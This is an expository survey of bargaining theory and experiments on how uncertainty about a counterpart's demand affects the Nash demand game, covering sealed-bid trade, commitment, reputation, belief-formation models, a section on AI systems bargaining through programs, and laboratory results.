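When h is 2, each party expects the other to have little room to give way, so it makes a more generous offer. A asked for a third of the pie under the power belief y² out of the same caution. The parties now trade over smaller gaps, but they lose a larger share of the possible gains because large gains are rare.

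With most other distributions, the best offers are no longer straight-line functions. Even uniform values allow many other equilibria. In one, the price is fixed at 1/2. The buyer bids 1/2 if its value is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks for 1/2 if its cost is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This equilibrium captures 75% of the possible gains from trade. In another, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks for 1, so they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for uniform values, with efficiency ranging from the best achievable down to zero, and finds a similar range for independent non-uniform values.

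To form a belief about the seller's offers, the buyer therefore has to know both the distribution of private values and which equilibrium the seller is playing. Laboratory evidence gives some support to the straight-line equilibrium. In the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade and behaved roughly as that equilibrium predicts.

### Could better rules avoid the loss?

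The parties might do better with another procedure, such as several rounds of offers or a mediator. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can make them trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Their theorem covers one buyer, one seller and one object. The buyer's and seller's values for the object are independent, each party knows only its own, and every value in its range is possible. The ranges must overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both parties are risk-neutral and free to walk away, and no outsider subsidises the trade.

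Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0.51 could always behave as if its value were 0.50. It would trade as often and at the same prices as a buyer with a value of 0.50, but gain 0.01 more from each trade. Its expected gain must therefore be higher than that buyer's by at least 0.01 times that buyer's probability of trading. If trade were fully efficient, a buyer with value v would trade with probability v. Adding up these increases from 0 gives it an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same argument, sellers also need an average gain of 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so somebody else would have to pay the difference.

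Ruling out some of the less valuable trades can reduce the gains a procedure has to leave to the parties. If they trade only when v exceeds c by at least g, the procedure must leave them a total of (1 − g)³/3. At g = 1/4 this is 9/64, exactly what those trades create. Therefore, no procedure can do better than the straight-line equilibrium when values are uniform.

The problem disappears if the ranges of possible buyer and seller values don't overlap. When every possible buyer values the object at more than 1 and every possible seller values it at less than 1, they can always trade at a price of 1. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their private information has little effect on their utility.

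In the sealed-bid trade, the parties miss out on gains because each can profit by pretending to have less room to compromise. This happens even when each knows exactly how the other party's offers depend on its value.

### A Nash solution for hidden types

Calculating the Nash solution requires both parties' utilities, but a party may not know the other's. In 1972, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended the solution to bargainers with private information. They treated each possible version of a party, or "type", as a separate bargainer and weighted its gain by its probability. If the types are independent, the solution maximises the product of all the types' gains, each raised to the power of that type's probability.

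Suppose a pie of size 1 has to be divided in the same way whatever B's fallback is. A's fallback is zero, and B's is either 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. If A gets x, the solution maximises

x · (1 − x)^(1/2) · (0.5 − x)^(1/2),

which gives A about 0.30. A would get 0.5 if B's fallback were known to be zero, and 0.25 if it were known to be 0.5. The result is closer to 0.25 because the type with the high fallback has less to gain, so a given loss is a larger percentage of its gain.

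In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) applies a version of this solution to parties that can't communicate and are unsure of each other's values. In his examples, the gains from cooperation shrink as each party becomes less confident that counterparts with different values exist.

### When backing down is costly

Besides being unsure what an agreement is worth, a party may be unsure whether its counterpart can back down from a demand. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that being unable to back down can be an advantage, because it forces the other side to choose between giving in and getting nothing.

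Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives the example of a union leader who may lose his job if he accepts less than he announced. In his model, the parties first state their demands. If these are incompatible, each party chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. A party that accepts incurs a penalty of k times the amount by which its share falls short of its demand, and both parties know each other's k.

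If k is 1 for both, either party can get anything from a third to two thirds of an evenly valued pie in equilibrium. If k is 10 for both, the range narrows to between 48% and 52%. If k is 20 for A and 10 for B, A gets between 65% and 68%. As k rises for both, their shares become proportional to their values of k, so a party that would lose twice as much by retreating gets twice as much of the pie. Unlike Nash's smoothing argument, this one singles out a division without assuming that the parties are unsure of anything.

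Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) studies parties who make their demands before they know what backing down will cost. Each then learns its own cost, but not the other's. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) analyzes a simplified version. Backing down is free with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it costs more than the whole pie, so the party keeps to its demand. If both parties back down, they settle halfway between their demands.

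Suppose q is 0.2 and the parties are about to ask for half each. If A asks for 0.6 instead, one of four things happens:

| A | B | Probability | A gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to back down | Free to back down | 64% | 0.55 |
| Stuck | Free to back down | 16% | 0.60 |
| Free to back down | Stuck | 16% | 0.50 |
| Stuck | Stuck | 4% | 0 |

A's expected payoff is 0.528, so A gains by asking for more, and B has the same incentive. In one equilibrium, both ask for 0.6, bargaining breaks down 4% of the time, and each gets 0.48 on average, which is less than if both had asked for half.

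Dutta shows that when q is below 1/2, every equilibrium involves some chance of breakdown. Even a small chance of being stuck makes a high demand tempting, because A is more likely to be stuck alone than stuck together with B. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which both ask for (1 + q)/2 and bargaining breaks down with probability q². If q is 0.9, they each ask for 0.95 and fail 81% of the time.

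### Where breakdown stops being possible

In many public disputes, each side can see how much the other would lose by retreating. Dutta's example is the campaigner Anna Hazare's dispute with the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides announced their demands, neither could be sure how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had far more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

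Dutta therefore considers parties who learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. If each cost is either zero or larger than the pie, both parties can still demand everything in equilibrium. But the result changes if intermediate costs are also possible.

He lets each party's cost range from zero to some maximum above the size of the pie, with every cost in that range possible. The costs are independent and have smooth probability densities. Dutta proves that bargaining cannot break down in equilibrium, and that an even split is an equilibrium, if

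F(k) ≤ k/K for every cost k from 0 to K,

where K is the party's maximum cost and F(k) is the probability that its cost is k or less. Both parties' distributions must meet this condition. In technical terms, each must first-order stochastically dominate the uniform distribution, so high costs are at least as likely as under that distribution. This uniform distribution describes the cost of retracting a demand, and has nothing to do with a uniform belief about the demand itself.

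To see why high costs prevent breakdown, suppose both parties ask for 0.6 and their costs of backing down are uniform from 0 to just above 1. A party is stuck if its cost exceeds the 0.4 it would receive by backing down, which happens about 60% of the time, so both are stuck about 36% of the time. If B asks for 0.4 instead, it gains 0.4 in those cases, or about 0.144 on average. It loses 0.2 when A would have backed down, which happens at most 40% of the time, for an average loss of at most 0.08. The gain exceeds the loss, so B should ask for less.

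The condition is sufficient for agreement, but not necessary. Dutta gives one example that does not meet it, in which both costs follow a Beta(2,15) distribution and average about 12% of the pie. Both parties ask for 0.5985 in equilibrium. The probability that both are stuck is about one in 100,000, so breakdown is possible but very rare. The parties lose much more from the cost of backing down, which averages about 7.6% of the pie.

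The theorem also needs a rule for cases where either party would do better to back down if the other held firm. Dutta assumes that the parties reach the "risk-dominant" outcome, which is the safer one to play when each is unsure what the other will do. If their demands are equal, the party with the lower cost of backing down does so. A party that raises its demand leaves less for the other to accept, which makes the other more likely to hold firm. Dutta states that this rule follows if the parties observe the costs with a little noise, but he leaves out the proof for independent costs. He does prove a related result for parties who face the same cost. If they observe it precisely enough and do not randomise over demands, bargaining never breaks down, whatever the cost's distribution.

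### Waiting for the other side to give in

Dutta's parties have one chance to back down, but in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul let parties hold out for as long as they like. Each party is either flexible or stubborn, and a stubborn party never accepts less than its demand. Flexible parties can pretend to be stubborn, so each side has to judge whether the other's demand is final.

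Suppose A and B both demand 0.6 of the pie and are equally patient. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is stubborn, and A thinks there is a 1% chance that B is. Giving in would get either of them 0.4 immediately. If both discount the future at 1% a week, waiting a week costs a party about 0.004. Holding out gains it an extra 0.2 if the other gives in. The two balance if the other party gives in at a rate of 2% a week. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, give the general formula for A's rate:

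r_B · (1 − a_A) / (a_A + a_B − 1),

where r_B is B's discount rate and a_A and a_B are the demands.

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it seems to be stubborn. At these rates, each party's apparent probability of being stubborn grows by 2% a week, so A's would take about 115 weeks to rise from 10% to 100%, and B's would take about 230 weeks to rise from 1%. But in equilibrium both must reach 100% at the same time, because a flexible B has no reason to wait once it is certain that A is stubborn.

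B therefore has to catch up at the start by giving in at once with an overall probability of 0.9. If B doesn't give in, A's estimate of the probability that B is stubborn then rises from 1% to 0.01/0.1 = 10%. Since a stubborn B never gives in, a flexible B must do so at once with a slightly higher probability, about 0.909. A flexible A gets 0.6 if B gives in immediately and a payoff worth 0.4 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.58, compared with 0.4 for a flexible B.

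A 10% chance of being stubborn is therefore enough to win most of the disputed amount, but only because B's chance is lower. If both chances were 10%, neither party would give in at once and each would expect 0.4 of the pie. The remaining fifth would be lost to delay and to cases where both are stubborn.

Asking for more also weakens a party's position. In the formula, a higher a_A means A gives in more slowly, so holding out is weaker evidence that A is stubborn. According to Ekmekci and Zhang, when the parties are very unlikely to be stubborn and stubborn parties might make many different demands, Abreu and Gul's model predicts almost immediate agreement. The division then depends only on how patient the parties are, and two equally patient parties get half each.

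This prediction depends on which demands stubborn parties make. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2020), stubborn parties choose their initial demand but can't retreat from it. A flexible party can then get almost any payoff up to half the pie, even when stubbornness is very unlikely. An unusual demand may convince the other side that a party is stubborn or that it is bluffing, depending on the equilibrium.

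Ekmekci and Zhang add the option to issue an ultimatum that sends the dispute to court. A party with a good case needs time to gather evidence, but always uses it once they have it. If A could go to court and hasn't, B may conclude that A has no evidence. The option can therefore hurt A, and it never helps A when A is very unlikely to have a good case.

### A counterpart who might yield

A may instead suspect that B is unusually willing to give way. In *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining*, Kambe (2013) studies parties who might accept an incompatible demand immediately, as long as it leaves them some minimum amount. In Nash's demand game, a small chance of facing such a party need not lead to incompatible demands, because anyone who tries to exploit that chance risks losing everything. Kambe therefore uses a milder rule in which, if neither party yields, both pay a bargaining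 cost and then divide the pie according to the more modest demand.

The order of the demands matters. If A goes first and only B might yield, A doesn't try to exploit this with a high demand as long as the probability that B yields is below 1/2. If A demanded a lot, a B that doesn't yield could demand slightly less than A does and get it.

The result is different if A goes first and is the one who might yield. Suppose A is the yielding type with probability 0.2, in which case it would accept as little as 0.1, and the bargaining cost is 0.02 each. A asks for about 0.54, and B asks for 0.9 in the hope that A yields. If A doesn't, A's more modest demand determines the division, and A gets about 0.52 after the bargaining cost. B's expected payoff is about 0.53. If neither party could be the yielding type, A would get 0.51 and B 0.49. B therefore gains from the possibility that A yields, and so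 does A if it doesn't.

When both parties make demands at the same time, B still wants to exploit an A that might yield, but each party also wants to ask for slightly less than the other. Kambe finds that they randomise between the highest demand a yielding party would accept and some lower ones, so their demands are incompatible.

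## Which beliefs about a counterpart's demand are reasonable?

A can't work out what B will demand just from knowing that B is rational. Game theorists have tried to narrow down A's belief by appealing to ignorance, by putting conditions on what A and B believe, by working out what B might expect, and by looking at past bargains. Most of these arguments lead to the Nash solution, but each relies on an assumption about B that A may have no grounds to make.

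### Does ignorance justify a uniform belief?

The usual argument for a uniform belief is the principle of insufficient reason, under which A should treat all demands as equally likely if A has no reason to think one more likely than another. Glycopantis and Muir defended their uniform beliefs this way.

However, a belief that is uniform over shares usually isn't uniform over utilities, and A's ignorance is no reason to prefer either uniform belief.

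A also knows that B is trying to do well. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes a way to use this knowledge. A first rules out every demand that would not be B's best choice under any belief about what A will demand. It then rules out demands that are best only if B expects A to make a demand that A has already ruled out for itself, and so on. Game theorists call the remaining choices "rationalizable".

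In the demand game with fallbacks of zero, A can't rule out any demand by B. If A asks for 0.1, B's best demand is 0.9, and if B asks for 0.9, A's best demand is 0.1. The same is true of any two demands that add up to 1. But this doesn't make all demands equally likely. Power beliefs with h = 2 and h = 1/2 don't rule out any demand either, and they lead A to ask for 1/3 when h = 2 and 2/3 when h = 1/2.

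According to Nakayama, Roth objected in *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979) that models like Anbar and Kalai's have no theory of how the parties come to hold particular beliefs. Anbar and Kalai's model explains why two parties with uniform beliefs reach the Nash solution, but not why they would have those beliefs.

### Nakayama's three conditions

Nakayama tried to supply the missing theory. A knows that B is also maximising its expected payoff, so A has to consider what B believes about A. A therefore has a pair of beliefs in mind: F, about B's demand, and G, which is what A thinks B believes about A's demand. Nakayama calls such a pair plausible if it meets three conditions:

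- The best demands under F and G form an efficient deal.
- No other efficient deal (x, y) has a higher value of F(y) · G(x), which Nakayama interprets as the probability that the deal is the outcome.
- The pair remains plausible if the set of feasible deals changes very slightly.

He proves that any pair meeting these conditions leads to the Nash solution. When the frontier and the beliefs are smooth, the first two conditions are enough. A's demand is already optimal, so a small move along the frontier that gives A 1% more utility must lower A's acceptance probability by 1%. The product of the two acceptance probabilities is at its maximum, so B's must rise by 1%. B's demand is also optimal, so B's utility must fall by 1%. A 1% gain for A matches a 1% loss for B only at the Nash solution.

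The second condition excludes unequal bargaining weights. The power beliefs F(y) = y² and G(x) = √x meet the first and third conditions because they lead to an efficient deal on every frontier. On an evenly valued pie, they lead to a deal that gives A 1/3 and B 2/3, where F(y) · G(x) is about 0.26. The product is higher, about 0.29, at a deal that gives A 1/5 and B 4/5, so the second condition rules out this pair of beliefs, much as Nash's symmetry axiom rules out weighted solutions.

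The third condition also restricts the shape of the beliefs near the Nash solution, where F(y) must be proportional to y and G(x) to x. Elsewhere, the beliefs don't have to be linear.

Two parties who are each certain that the other will demand 0.5 fail this test. If B's utilities are multiplied by 1.02, and any above 1 are excluded, both parties ask for 0.51. A's demand leaves only 0.50 for B, so the 2% change causes bargaining to break down.

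### How much do the conditions assume?

Uniform beliefs meet Nakayama's requirement of linearity, but he calls the uniform pair the least plausible in the class of beliefs that meet his first two conditions and are linear near the solution. He thinks a more plausible pair would put almost all the probability close to the Nash solution.

A belief concentrated near 1/2 has to take an unusual form to make A ask for half. If A values every part of the pie equally, asking for half is optimal only if the density of A's belief about B's demand is at most 2 at 1/2. A normal belief centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a density of about 40 there, so it doesn't meet this condition. One concentrated belief that does gives a probability of about 96% to B asking for exactly 0.49 and spreads the rest evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. A then asks for 0.5, but A has to be nearly sure that B will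 ask for slightly less than B really does.

The first condition assumes much of what the model was supposed to explain. Nakayama argues that it would be irrational for a party to assume a pair of beliefs that leads to an inefficient outcome. But A's belief is a forecast of what B will do, so if the evidence suggests that B will demand too much, A has no reason to expect otherwise just because breakdown would be wasteful.

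The second condition is hard to interpret. Bastianello and LiCalzi also multiply acceptance probabilities, but in their model one mediator judges how likely each of two independent parties is to accept. Nakayama multiplies A's estimate of its own success by B's estimate of its own. With uniform beliefs and an evenly valued pie, the product at the Nash solution is 1/4, although the deal is certain. Neither party has a clear reason to want this product to be as high as possible.

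One advantage of the theorem is that A and B only need to accept the same conditions, not share a particular pair of beliefs. Every pair that meets the conditions leads to the same deal, so their demands will be compatible even if A has one such pair in mind and B has another.

### Working out what the other side expects

John Harsanyi proposed that A should derive its belief about B's demand from what B might expect A to do. Kamijo sets out the steps for two parties who are unsure which of two efficient equilibria they will play, such as one that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 and another that gives them half each.

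A supposes that B thinks A will ask for 0.6 with probability q and 0.5 otherwise. B can ask for 0.4 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 0.5 and get it with probability 1 − q, so B asks for 0.4 if q is above 0.2. A doesn't know q and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it thinks there is an 80% chance that B will ask for 0.4. A therefore expects to get 0.48 on average by asking for 0.6. It is sure of getting 0.5 by asking for half, so it asks for half.

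B reasons the same way. A would ask for 0.6 only if it thought the chance of B asking for 0.4 was above 5/6, so B thinks A will ask for half with probability 5/6. Asking for half therefore gives B an expected share of about 0.417, slightly more than the 0.4 it could get for certain. Both parties choose the even split, which in Harsanyi and Selten's terms "risk-dominates" the other equilibrium.

Kamijo proves that, of any two efficient equilibria, the one with the larger Nash product wins this comparison. The Nash solution therefore beats every alternative if only one deal maximises the product. Harsanyi and Selten showed this in 1988 for a simpler game in which the parties get nothing unless their demands add up to exactly the whole pie.

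This method also uses the principle of insufficient reason, but applies it to B's belief instead of B's demand. That avoids the choice between shares and utilities, since q is a probability. A still has no evidence that every value of q is equally likely, and a small change in A's belief about q can reverse the result. Suppose A thinks q is t or less with probability t^1.2. A's expected value for q, the probability B assigns to A asking for 0.6, then rises from 50% to 55%. The chance that B asks for 0.4 rises to about 86%, so A expects 0.51 from asking for 0.6 and does so. If B still reasons as before, it asks for 0.5 and bargaining breaks down.

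### From initial beliefs to an equilibrium

Two parties who each respond to an initial belief, or "prior", about the other's demand may make incompatible demands. In 1975, Harsanyi proposed the tracing procedure, which describes how they might revise their plans before acting. Each party starts with its best reply to its prior and then gradually gives more weight to what the other is planning.

Liu (2011), in *Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure*, gives the formula for the simplest version. At stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, a party evaluates each choice by

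t · (its payoff against the other's current plan) + (1 − t) · (its payoff against its prior).

At t = 0, only the prior matters. At t = 1, the parties play the original game, and their plans form an equilibrium.

For example, suppose A can demand 0.5 or 0.6, and B can demand 0.4 or 0.5. A starts out 90% sure that B will ask for 0.4, and B starts out 90% sure that A will ask for 0.5. So A first plans to ask for 0.6 and B for 0.5, which add up to more than 1. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's planned demand. Asking for 0.6 is worth 0.54(1 − t) to A, which falls below the safe 0.5 at t = 0.07. Asking for 0.5 is worth 0.45(1 − t) to B, which doesn't fall below the safe 0.4 until t = 0.11. A therefore switches to 0.5 before B lowers its demand, and each gets half.

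If A's prior is 95% instead of 90%, A holds out until t = 0.12. This difference of five percentage points is enough to make B concede first, and A gets 0.6.

Tracing explains how the parties' expectations come to agree, but Harsanyi acknowledges that the solution depends heavily on the priors. Liu proves that, in any game with a finite number of choices, every equilibrium is the end point of the procedure for at least one set of priors. If demands must be in whole cents, for instance, any efficient split can result from some set of priors.

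Harsanyi assumes that everyone computes the priors from the game in the same way. Liu allows for players who lack enough information to settle on a single probability distribution, and represents their uncertainty with a set of distributions. In the demand game, A could respond to such uncertainty by comparing how each demand performs under several beliefs:

| A asks for | Expected payoff if h = 2 | Expected payoff if h = 1/2 |
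|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 0.272 |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| 2/3 | 0.074 | 0.385 |

Asking for half is never the best choice here, but it lowers A's expected payoff by at most 16% compared with the best choice. Asking for 1/3 can lower it by 29%, and asking for 2/3 can lower it by 50%. If A thinks either belief could be right, it has a reason to ask for half without believing that all demands are equally likely.

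### Learning from past bargains

A may have better evidence if many people have already faced the same problem. In a 1993 model by the economist Peyton Young, members of two populations meet in pairs and play the demand game. Each looks at a sample of recent demands from the other population and usually makes the best reply to them, with occasional mistakes. Beliefs therefore come from custom, so if B's predecessors nearly always asked for 40 out of 100, A expects 40 and asks for 60.

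Mistakes overturn some customs more easily than others. Suppose A's population normally gets 60 and B's gets 40, and demands are whole numbers. If more than 1/60 of the demands in A's sample (1.7%) were for 41, A does better by asking for 59. B does better by asking for 39 only if more than 1/40 of the demands in its sample (2.5%) were for 61. It takes fewer mistakes to make A concede, so the custom tends to shift towards an even split. At 50 each, the threshold is 2% for both populations, so neither side's mistakes are more effective than the other's. As mistakes become very rare, the populations spend almost all their time close to the Nash solution.

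The most stable custom also depends on the size of the samples. If A's sample is twice as large as B's, it takes twice as many mistakes to make up the same percentage of A's sample, and the most stable custom gives A two thirds of the pie. A's population benefits from having more information because a few unusual demands are less likely to change its members' minds.

A bargainer could try to gain an advantage by predicting how the other party will reply to past demands and choosing the best reply to that. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, find that this sometimes helps, but that the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

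However, long-run outcomes may be too distant to matter to any one bargainer. Axtell, Epstein and Young point out that the methods used to find these outcomes are less informative about shorter periods, and that a society can remain for a long time in a pattern that won't last forever. A bargainer who lives under a 60–40 custom should expect the next counterpart to follow it, even if the custom will eventually disappear.

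In Young's model, unlike in the arguments from ignorance, the parties have a record of what people in B's position actually ask for. But the record helps only if the next negotiation is similar to the earlier ones and each party wants to know what the other is likely to demand.

### Reasons not to learn the other's demand

*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that capable AI systems may prefer not to find out each other's demands before committing to their own, if learning about the other side could lead to a worse deal. Their expectations may then be wrong, whereas standard theory often assumes that rational parties will play an equilibrium and therefore have correct expectations.

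This argument uses a model from DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, in which two AI systems negotiate through programs. Each program determines its system's demand and can take the other system's program into account. The systems can make fully credible commitments and have no private information about their circumstances. Before committing, they can also open or close channels for learning about each other's commitments.

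Suppose B can inspect A's program before choosing its own, which would let B avoid an incompatible demand. A can anticipate this and write a program that demands half the pie if B hasn't looked and 80% if it has. A reasons that a party who looks first probably intends to adapt to what it sees.

If B looks, it is sure to get 0.2. If it commits to asking for 0.5 without looking, it gets 0.5 only if A's demand is compatible. If B gets nothing when the demands are incompatible, it prefers not to look when it thinks the chance of compatibility is above 40%. If incompatible demands instead lead to a conflict in which B loses as much as the whole pie is worth, the threshold rises to 80%. DiGiovanni likewise says that B's choice depends on its values, its tolerance for risk and its chances in a conflict.

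B could instead commit to a program that makes a high demand but lowers it if the two demands are incompatible. A then has a reason to ask for more from any program of this kind. (DiGiovanni excludes some renegotiation programs, which are related to proposals called safe Pareto improvements, because a party that raises its demand to exploit them loses the chance to renegotiate.)

This argument depends on A being able to detect whether B has looked, or whether B's program adapts. If B could inspect A's program in secret, A couldn't punish it for looking. DiGiovanni argues that being intelligent and able to make commitments doesn't guarantee agreement, not that incompatible demands are inevitable or that risking conflict is always rational.

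### Could AI systems predict each other anyway?

DiGiovanni considers three objections. The first is that rational agents should have well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that events they assign a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. They could learn from each other's past behaviour without inspecting the program for the current negotiation. DiGiovanni replies that past behaviour could support many different forecasts. B's earlier decisions reflected its beliefs at the time, which may have changed, and the stakes may have been much lower.

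This reply is convincing for a first negotiation over something unusually valuable. It is weaker for bargains that AI systems make thousands of times under similar conditions, where A could learn how often B makes each demand, as Young's bargainers do. A also doesn't need an accurate forecast to avoid breakdown, since parties who overestimate each other's demands usually still reach a deal.

Another objection is that rational agents reason alike, so A can predict B by asking what it would do in B's position. DiGiovanni answers that agents can reason differently without making obvious mistakes. There may be several groups of similar agents, whose members can accurately predict only others in their own group. DiGiovanni also quotes the economist David Pearce, who argued in 1984 that predicting someone by imagining oneself in their position assumes that they have only one rational choice, whereas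 the demand game has many.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives reasons to expect such differences between AI systems. A system's expectations of others could depend on random features of its training or on the agents it trained against, and further evidence might not remove the difference. Two systems could try to agree on a common prior or bargaining rule, but each choice would favour one of them, so they would face another bargaining problem. Harsanyi assumes this agreement when he assumes that everyone computes the same prior.

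DiGiovanni's answer shows that similarity isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how common similarity will be. Two copies of the same system might predict each other very well. If each is sure that the other will make the same demand as it does, both should ask for half of a pie they value equally, since any higher demand would fail. But even copies might have different fallbacks or have seen different evidence, which would give them reasons to make different demands.

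The last objection is that equilibrium models describe observed behaviour well. DiGiovanni replies that people routinely depart from equilibrium, even when their options are much simpler than a choice between programs. This is too sweeping for bargaining experiments, since subjects in the sealed-bid trades described earlier behaved roughly as one equilibrium predicts. But those subjects only had to choose a number. A system that chooses a program also has to predict how the other program will respond to it, so the subjects' behaviour is weak evidence that the system's predictions will be right.

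## What do people and language models do in demand games?

People who have learned to expect different demands can settle on different splits of the same pie. These expectations last if people do well by acting on them, and otherwise people gradually change their demands. Language models usually reach a deal too, but sometimes on terms that equilibrium theory doesn't predict.

### Experience with stubborn and yielding opponents

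Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, used programmed opponents to give people different expectations. In each game, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, which was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Since each player wins either the prize or nothing, utility is proportional to the number of tickets, whatever the player's attitude to risk. The Nash solution is therefore 50 tickets each. But giving 20 tickets to the $40 player and 80 to the $10 player may seem fairer, because both then win $8 on average.

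In earlier experiments that Roth and Schoumaker review, players who knew only their own prize usually split the tickets about evenly. When both players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets. Knowing the prizes doesn't change which deals are possible or how much utility each player gets from a ticket. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that it changed what the players expected each other to accept.

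They tested this idea on 30 students, in three groups of ten, who each played 25 games. Each game began as an ordinary demand game, but if the demands added up to more than 100, each player chose between repeating the demand and accepting the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, both got nothing. In the first 15 games, two of the groups were playing against a computer without knowing it:

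- In the 20–80 group, the $40 players' opponents demanded 75 to 80 tickets and never gave way. The $10 players' opponents settled for 20.
- In the 50–50 group, the $10 players' opponents demanded 45 to 50 tickets and never gave way. The $40 players' opponents settled for 50.

The third group was a control, whose members played each other throughout. From game 16 on, everyone played people from their own group and could see how each counterpart had behaved in games 11 to 15.

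| Group | $40 player's average share in deals | Tickets unclaimed per deal | Breakdowns in 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 27.3 | about 3 | 9 |
| Control | 43.2 | about 1 | 15 |
| 50–50 | 49.7 | about 0.1 | 9 |

The differences in shares showed no sign of fading over the last ten games. The control group had the most breakdowns, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Beliefs about the opponent could produce these results. Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. The $40 player can accept 20 or repeat the demand for 50, which succeeds only if the other gives way. Repeating is better if the chance that the other also repeats is below 60%. For the $10 player, who can accept 50 or repeat the demand for 80, the limit is 37.5%. In Harsanyi's theory, the player with the lower limit, here the $10 player, concedes. But a $40 player whose last 15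 opponents all refused to give way will probably put the chance of another refusal well above 60% and accept 20.

Roth and Schoumaker changed the players' beliefs without measuring them, so each player's expectations have to be inferred from how they played. Those expectations may also have lasted partly because the screen kept showing the records from games 11 to 15, which the players could no longer change. Because the ten people in each group played each other repeatedly, the 50 games in a group are much weaker evidence than 50 independent games would be.

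### Which expectations last?

*Focal Points and Bargaining* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues, 1993) reports a larger experiment with 252 students in 21 groups of 12. The students played ten practice games against robots, then 40 games against each other. They switched between the roles of player I, who could get at most 10 lottery tickets per game, and player II, who could get at most 5. During practice, the robots' demands moved towards one of four focal points (outcomes that stand out as natural places to agree): equal gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash solution or the utilitarian solution, which has the largest total payoff.

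The researchers also blurred the frontier, so demands slightly beyond it had some chance of success. As in Nash's smoothing argument, this ruled out most efficient splits as equilibria. Demands moved in steps of 0.1, which left 12 equilibria in which trade was possible, from 6.3 for player I and 3.6 for player II to 9.3 for player I and 2.5 for player II. The equal-gains and utilitarian points lie outside this range.

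The table shows player I's demand followed by player II's, averaged over the median demands in each group:

| Robots moved towards | Focal point | First two real games | Last two games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1, 4.1 | 4.8, 3.8 | 6.7, 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8, 3.4 | 6.5, 3.3 | 7.6, 3.2 |
| Nash | 8.4, 2.9 | 8.0, 3.0 | 8.3, 3.0 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9, 2.1 | 9.0, 2.3 | 8.5, 2.8 |

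Ten practice games were enough to bring people close to any of the four points, but those who started near equal gains or the utilitarian solution then moved away. By the end, the median demands were almost perfect replies to each other, so changing one would typically have gained a player only about 0.03 tickets, worth a third of a cent. Individual players were less precise, and in several groups some still gave up more than half a ticket per game.

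A group's starting point still affected its final demands. In the five groups that practised near equal gains, player I's final median demand was between 6.35 and 7.20. In the five that practised near the utilitarian point, it was between 7.85 and 9.30. Forty games therefore removed expectations that were out of equilibrium, but the groups ended up at different equilibria.

The 20–80 split in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment could last because a $40 player who expected the other to insist on 80 tickets could do no better than accept 20. In the second experiment, people making demands near equal gains could do better by changing them. In two groups, the median demands in the first real games were 4.7 for player I and 3.8 for player II, and player I could have gained about 0.7 tickets on average by asking for more. The frontier was fairly flat near equal gains, so each 0.1 that player II left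 unclaimed let player I ask for almost 0.4 more. This may explain why demands moved in player I's favour.

Binmore and colleagues gave their subjects much of the information they needed to form a belief about an opponent's demand. A display showed the last demand each possible opponent had made in the relevant role, and a marker showed how much a new demand would earn on average against those demands. Five further groups practised near equal gains without the marker, and they also moved away from equal gains, to an average of 7.3 and 3.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people respond to a visible record, but weaker evidence of what they would expect without one.

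*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* cites both experiments as evidence that precedents can have lasting effects, and notes that precedents may also be related to people's judgements of what is right. The two seem to have been related for Binmore and colleagues' subjects. After the last game, the median demand that a group's members called fair for player I was close to the median demand they had been making. This relationship was much weaker for individuals, so people in the same group could disagree about what was fair.

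### Breakdown, caution and unclaimed gains

If uncertainty makes people ask for too little, they should demand more when their counterpart is easier to predict. *The role of strategic uncertainty in games* (Feltovich and Swierzbinski, 2011) tested this with a demand game in which one player had an outside option. In a second version, the players could first exchange non-binding messages, and in a third they could also agree on a binding contract.

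Outcomes were more efficient when players could send messages than in the basic game, and more efficient again when they could make contracts. People opted out less often and were less likely to ask for too little, as the earlier calculations of safety margins predict. But talking may also make people friendlier, so better predictions of the other player's demand may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers varied uncertainty by changing the rules of the game, so the results show how uncertainty affected demands but not what each player believed.

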